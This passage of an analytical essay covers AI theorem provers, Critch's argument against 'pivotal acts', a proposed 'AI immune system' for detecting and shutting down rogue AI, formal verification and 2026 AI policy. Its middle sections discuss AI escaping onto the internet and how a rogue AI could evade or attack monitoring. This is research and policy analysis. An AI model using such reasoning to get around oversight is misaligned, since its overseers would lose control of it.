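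Mathematics avoids the first of these problems. A failed proof uses a little computing time and harms nobody, so builders can train a prover on as many attempts as they have computing power for.

### Purpose-built provers and general models

DeepMind has since built something close to Yudkowsky's shallow prover. In AlphaProof, a network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of a Lean proof, suggests next steps and estimates how hard the rest will be. A separate search program modelled on AlphaZero tries the suggestions, and Lean checks each one. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes training AlphaProof on about 80 million formal problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each. Together with a companion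 system for geometry, it scored at silver-medal level.

AlphaProof operated narrowly, but it relied on general models. A version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into the 80 million formal ones. At the Olympiad, Gemini also guessed answers to the four problems that required a specific answer. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong guesses and proved three of the four right answers. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research mathematics needs new ones.

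General models caught up within a year. Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limits. Specialized models' advantage in writing formal proofs also shrank. According to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), general models often needed special training in Lean a few years ago, but recent ones have significantly narrowed the gap.

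The specially trained Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, a hard competition for undergraduates. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other systems solved all 12. One of them, Numina-Lean-Agent, is essentially Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, with extra tools.

The DeepMind paper *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two approaches directly. The team first tested a system that combined Gemini with AlphaProof and a program that ranked and recombined partial proofs. It solved 9 of 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The team then gave those 9 to Gemini alone, which wrote Lean and read the error messages. It solved all 9, though it cost more on the harder ones. The team didn't try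 Gemini alone on the other problems, so the comparison can't show whether it would have solved any that the full system missed.

The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 is a good example of how general models solved the famous problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an unreleased model running as groups of agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

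The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. Eighty-eight hours after the first agents started, it found a proof that infinite speeds can occur under a smooth outside force. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* puts the computing cost at several million dollars and credits two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with the strategy the proof relied on.

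OpenAI presents the model as a sign of what to expect from upcoming models, though it doesn't call it general-purpose. The model's agents read other people's work, wrote programs and explained their findings to one another, none of which AlphaProof can do. In August, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already judged in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) that AI was superhuman at advanced mathematics, coding and hacking, and feared that it would soon be superhuman at everything else.

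The systems that solved the famous problems also write software and find security flaws, so their skill is already not confined to mathematics. This supports Yudkowsky's point about timing, since he told Ngo that much of his concern was about what happens first, rather than what is possible in principle.

A narrow prover might have been able to do the same. Companies sell general models and have good reason to spend far more on them, so comparing the two designs is not a fair test. Specialised training also still helps. *AIProver* (2026) describes a Lean specialist that scored below Claude Code when each worked alone on formalising research mathematics. Claude Code's score rose from 41.9% to 79.8% when it did the planning and left the Lean to the specialist. So some of the skill can be separated from general ability, but the general model still did the planning, which worries Yudkowsky more.

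A model's results also depend on the software built around it. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of one conjecture in geometry, even with an expert guiding it. Pharos, which organises many copies of the same model like a research group, found a new proof in 20 hours without help. A search program might improve a narrower network's results as much, although nobody has yet shown this on a famous problem.

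The prediction in the 2022 sequel now looks doubtful. The proofs of 2026 are new, so the models pass the test Yudkowsky set for the imaginary economist. Mowshowitz reports a consensus that Astra is not AGI, though he thinks the opposite view is reasonable. If today's models have little general intelligence, AI can do far more without much of it than Yudkowsky expected. He could answer that they already have a good deal of it. That would be consistent with the prediction, but the models would then be poor evidence that mathematical skill can stay narrow.

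A narrow prover would be easier to build now than in 2021, because general models could supply practice problems, as Gemini did for AlphaProof, and finished proofs to learn from. But this method requires general models to exist first, and the narrow prover was supposed to make them unnecessary.

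## Critch's case for change through many institutions instead of one act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that the world must change a great deal to survive AGI, but thinks it is a mistake to look for one actor to change it. If many institutions share the work, a superhuman prover only has to supply something they can use, rather than stop every rival by itself.

### The argument of April 2022

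In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he examines an argument that he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of all the others, for instance with nanotechnology that targets GPUs.

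Critch accepts the first step, and he accepts the second with one change. He would say that "the world" lets other projects continue, because the third step follows only if the first group alone can act. He expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. The company could show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those outsiders could then help regulate AI.

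Critch's logic is sound, since the first two steps show only that somebody has to stop the later projects. But one commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts aren't making a logical mistake and are just much more pessimistic about persuading institutions. The commenter asked what good it does to call something the UN's job if nobody can make the UN care, and added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another suspected that most supporters give their own strategy a low chance of success and regulation an even lower one. So Critch and his critics disagree mainly about how likely institutions are to act.

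Critch also argues that intending such an act does harm years before anyone has an AGI. A company with this plan has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They will find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, and as the staff grows they will start to distrust one another. If they ever get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Rivals who hear of the plan from former employees will fear for their property and safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. Critch does not support these predictions with examples of organisations where this happened.

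One objection was that a company's intentions hardly matter because it would ask its AGI what to do, and an aligned AGI would talk its owners out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. That might be true on the day of the act, but rivals would still spend the years before wondering whether the AGI would be aligned.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. One such tool is a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that disables electronics. But he objects to AGI companies being the ones who plan to build these tools.

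### The "AI immune system"

Critch returned to the subject in June 2022, after *AGI Ruin* appeared, with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022). He quotes Yudkowsky's claim that no pivotal weak act exists and agrees with it. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody will need a powerful and therefore dangerous AI, but Critch concludes that no single actor should attempt the whole change, because anything strong enough to make it alone is unsafe.

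Critch calls a world made much safer a pivotal outcome, however it comes about. A pivotal process reaches that outcome through separate steps by many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of EMP emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if some states and companies designed the emitters and others installed them in their own territory. Critch thinks the process would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because it would alarm fewer people. He does not predict that it will succeed, and he sets aside whether the immune system would be enough.

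Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such plans are scary. His questions are fair because Critch defines how many actors take part but not how much force they use, so a coalition of states could be as coercive as a single company.

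Other participants considered whether anyone could build the monitoring system, and one argued that every version has a serious flaw. An imprecise detector that is quick to act would shut down computers everywhere, and one that is slow to act would miss rogue AIs. A precise detector that nobody updates would have to keep working on new kinds of AI. If people update it, a rogue AI could attack the updates.

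One participant, a career hardware and software engineer, was more hopeful about security. In the engineer's design, the computers that inspect internet traffic can send only short, fixed-format alerts to a central machine, and people review each alert before acting on it. An attacker who took over an inspecting computer could send false alerts or hide real ones, but could not take control of the central machine. The engineer was less hopeful about detection, and doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour. The engineer also suspected that an EMP emitter would in practice be a missile, which would be a problem if the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia.

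A theorem prover could help with part of this design by proving that no alert would let an attacker take over the central machine. It could not prove that the system recognises rogue AIs, because nobody has defined "rogue AI" precisely enough to state the theorem.

### How much a partial contribution is worth

A commenter on Critch's first post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no new technology. Realistic plans need some of each. The commenter also thought that a potentially dangerous AI should be as weak as its job allows, just as a phone app should have as few permissions as possible.

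Yudkowsky assumes very little political ability and considers how much technical power would make up for it. Critch's approach relies more on political ability, so a weak AI might be strong enough to do its part. But it is harder to tell whether all the parts together would be enough for safety.

In reply to Critch, Bensinger worried that thinking in terms of processes would encourage needlessly complicated plans, whose many steps and actors hide the work that actually saves the world and make flaws harder to spot. He also thought committees would slow down the most careful projects, which he already expected to be slower than their careless rivals. He distinguished between an action that is unlikely to cause harm and one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. For example, when US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack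 of testing did much more damage.

Another participant objected that the term "pivotal act" imposes an artificial cut-off. By definition, it excludes a programme with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously, and any set of small changes that work only in combination. If that programme worked and won over a fifth of the remaining developers each year, it would reach about two-thirds of all developers in five years. That might be enough to win support for strict regulation, but a third of developers would still be careless, and Yudkowsky thinks one careless project is enough to destroy the world. So on his assumptions, gradual change can succeed only if it leads to rules that bind the developers it fails to persuade.

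Bensinger replied that whether change is usually gradual has no bearing on whether gradual change would be enough here. He estimated that if something does save the future, there is roughly a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. The other participant gave similar odds to acts planned as pivotal acts. Bensinger proposed that each side encourage people to take the other's option seriously. That seems sensible, since neither estimate had much evidence behind it.

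### Formally verified software

The immune system begins with a much more secure internet, and a theorem prover could clearly help build one by formally verifying software. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that about a quarter of software fixes that passed every hidden test were still flawed.

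Proofs have been too expensive for most software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) notes in its call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or some 340 lines per person per year. But in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, expert attackers could not break verified flight software, including software for a manned helicopter.

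AI is now making formal verification easier. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which off-the-shelf models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean. Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's work on the subject, describes a larger example in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026). A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The theorem covers only files the program compressed itself, so proving the program safe against an attacker's malformed file would require another theorem.

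Earlier AI tools mostly proved many small, separate statements. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026), an AI produced one large, coherent proof under a user's guidance. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes general coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, replacing the elaborate software that earlier provers relied on and getting better results. So the best AI for software verification, as for research mathematics, is currently a general one.

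Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed using such proofs to control AGI itself. They divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary knowledge and algorithms, writing a specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that it does. AI would do most of the work, but people would control the specification, with AI's help. Powerful chips would then run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with safety standards. If every maker of such chips had to build them this way, a careless project would have nothing to run its AI on, which is close to what *AGI Ruin* requires of a pivotal act. But the prover would not bring this about, because governments would have to impose the rule on the whole industry and somebody would have to deal with the chips that already exist.

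They would also need specifications for the standards. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but they set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" as much harder. Even for ordinary software, *SWE-Proof* identifies writing specifications as the main unsolved problem. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends careful review and fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what goes wrong.

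Hardware can also behave in ways that a proof about software doesn't cover. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Omohundro thinks a full defence would probably need a model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. The engineer in Critch's thread considered the danger exaggerated, because the attack requires many conditions to be met and had no known use outside research in eight years. Many other attacks don't depend on faulty code. ARIA estimates that attacks that need no phishing, other deception or tampering with suppliers account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

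The plan's supporters have made little progress with physical objects. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. A sceptic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would design, verify and build three such locks by the end of 2026. The supporter later put the chance of success below 10% because no relevant project had started.

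### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began as something close to a pivotal process. It grew out of Dalrymple's (2023) *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which suggested that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might make powerful AI safe. In 2024, the programme set out to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checked those guarantees.

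ARIA has since dropped two parts of that plan. In November 2025 it stopped funding specialised AI for the task because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, ARIA, 2025). It moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

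It is now a £59 million programme, and its current page, *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA, 2026), lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In August 2026, ARIA moved the whole field of research into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to ARIA's notice, the field's remit continues in full and no active funding was affected, so the reorganisation was not a retreat. The programme did retreat in May, when it gave up on early agreement about the gatekeeper, the part most likely to restrain reckless developers.

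Verified software would still be useful, since it could make it harder to steal a powerful AI or to use one to bring down a power grid. But it would protect a careless company's data centres just as well, and it wouldn't stop that company from building an AGI. Ammann makes a related point about institutions, that a proof is useful only to the extent that parties are willing to act on it.

### The political response in 2026

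Critch expected demonstrations of surprising capabilities to win over influential outsiders, and 2026 provided many such demonstrations. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His call partly answers the commenter who doubted that anyone could make the UN care, though he cannot compel governments to agree to a framework.

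Six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks earlier, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

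Some American states have gone further and passed binding laws. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), describes three of them:

| State | In force | Main duties of large developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
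| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois audits the first that any state has required. These duties would give governments better information, but none of them is a general halt on building more powerful AI. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

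The famous proofs also probably didn't prompt the state laws, because California's law was in force and Illinois had passed its own before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The cryptographic weaknesses are a better example of what Critch had in mind, because the companies took a surprising discovery to the government and officials treated it as serious. His forecast looks half right. Outsiders have become more concerned and have started to regulate, but the countries and companies whose participation matters most have not accepted common limits.

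### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI's campaign for an international halt also depends on governments. In *The Problem*, published in 2025, the institute argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. In Critch's terms, a halt would be a pivotal outcome reached through a pivotal process, since many states would have to agree to and enforce it. Bensinger, of MIRI, gave this route low odds in 2022.

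This changes MIRI's strategy without contradicting Yudkowsky's claim about pivotal weak acts, because governments could agree to a halt without help from any AI. MIRI still wants to stop every project that might build a dangerous AGI, which goes far beyond the disclosure and audits in the state laws. But governments would now do the stopping, openly and before a powerful AI existed, whereas in the GPU-burning example a developer with such an AI would impose its will on everyone else. A treaty therefore fits Critch's view that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to shut down their rivals.

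Yudkowsky's questions for Critch also apply to a treaty, since somebody would have to monitor the world's computing power and deal with countries that refused. A prover might make monitoring easier. Goldhaber and Omohundro propose hardware that could verify whether the parties to a treaty were running only permitted AI systems, and proofs could help show that this hardware worked as specified. But chipmakers have little reason to restrict their own products until governments require it, so the treaty would probably have to come first.
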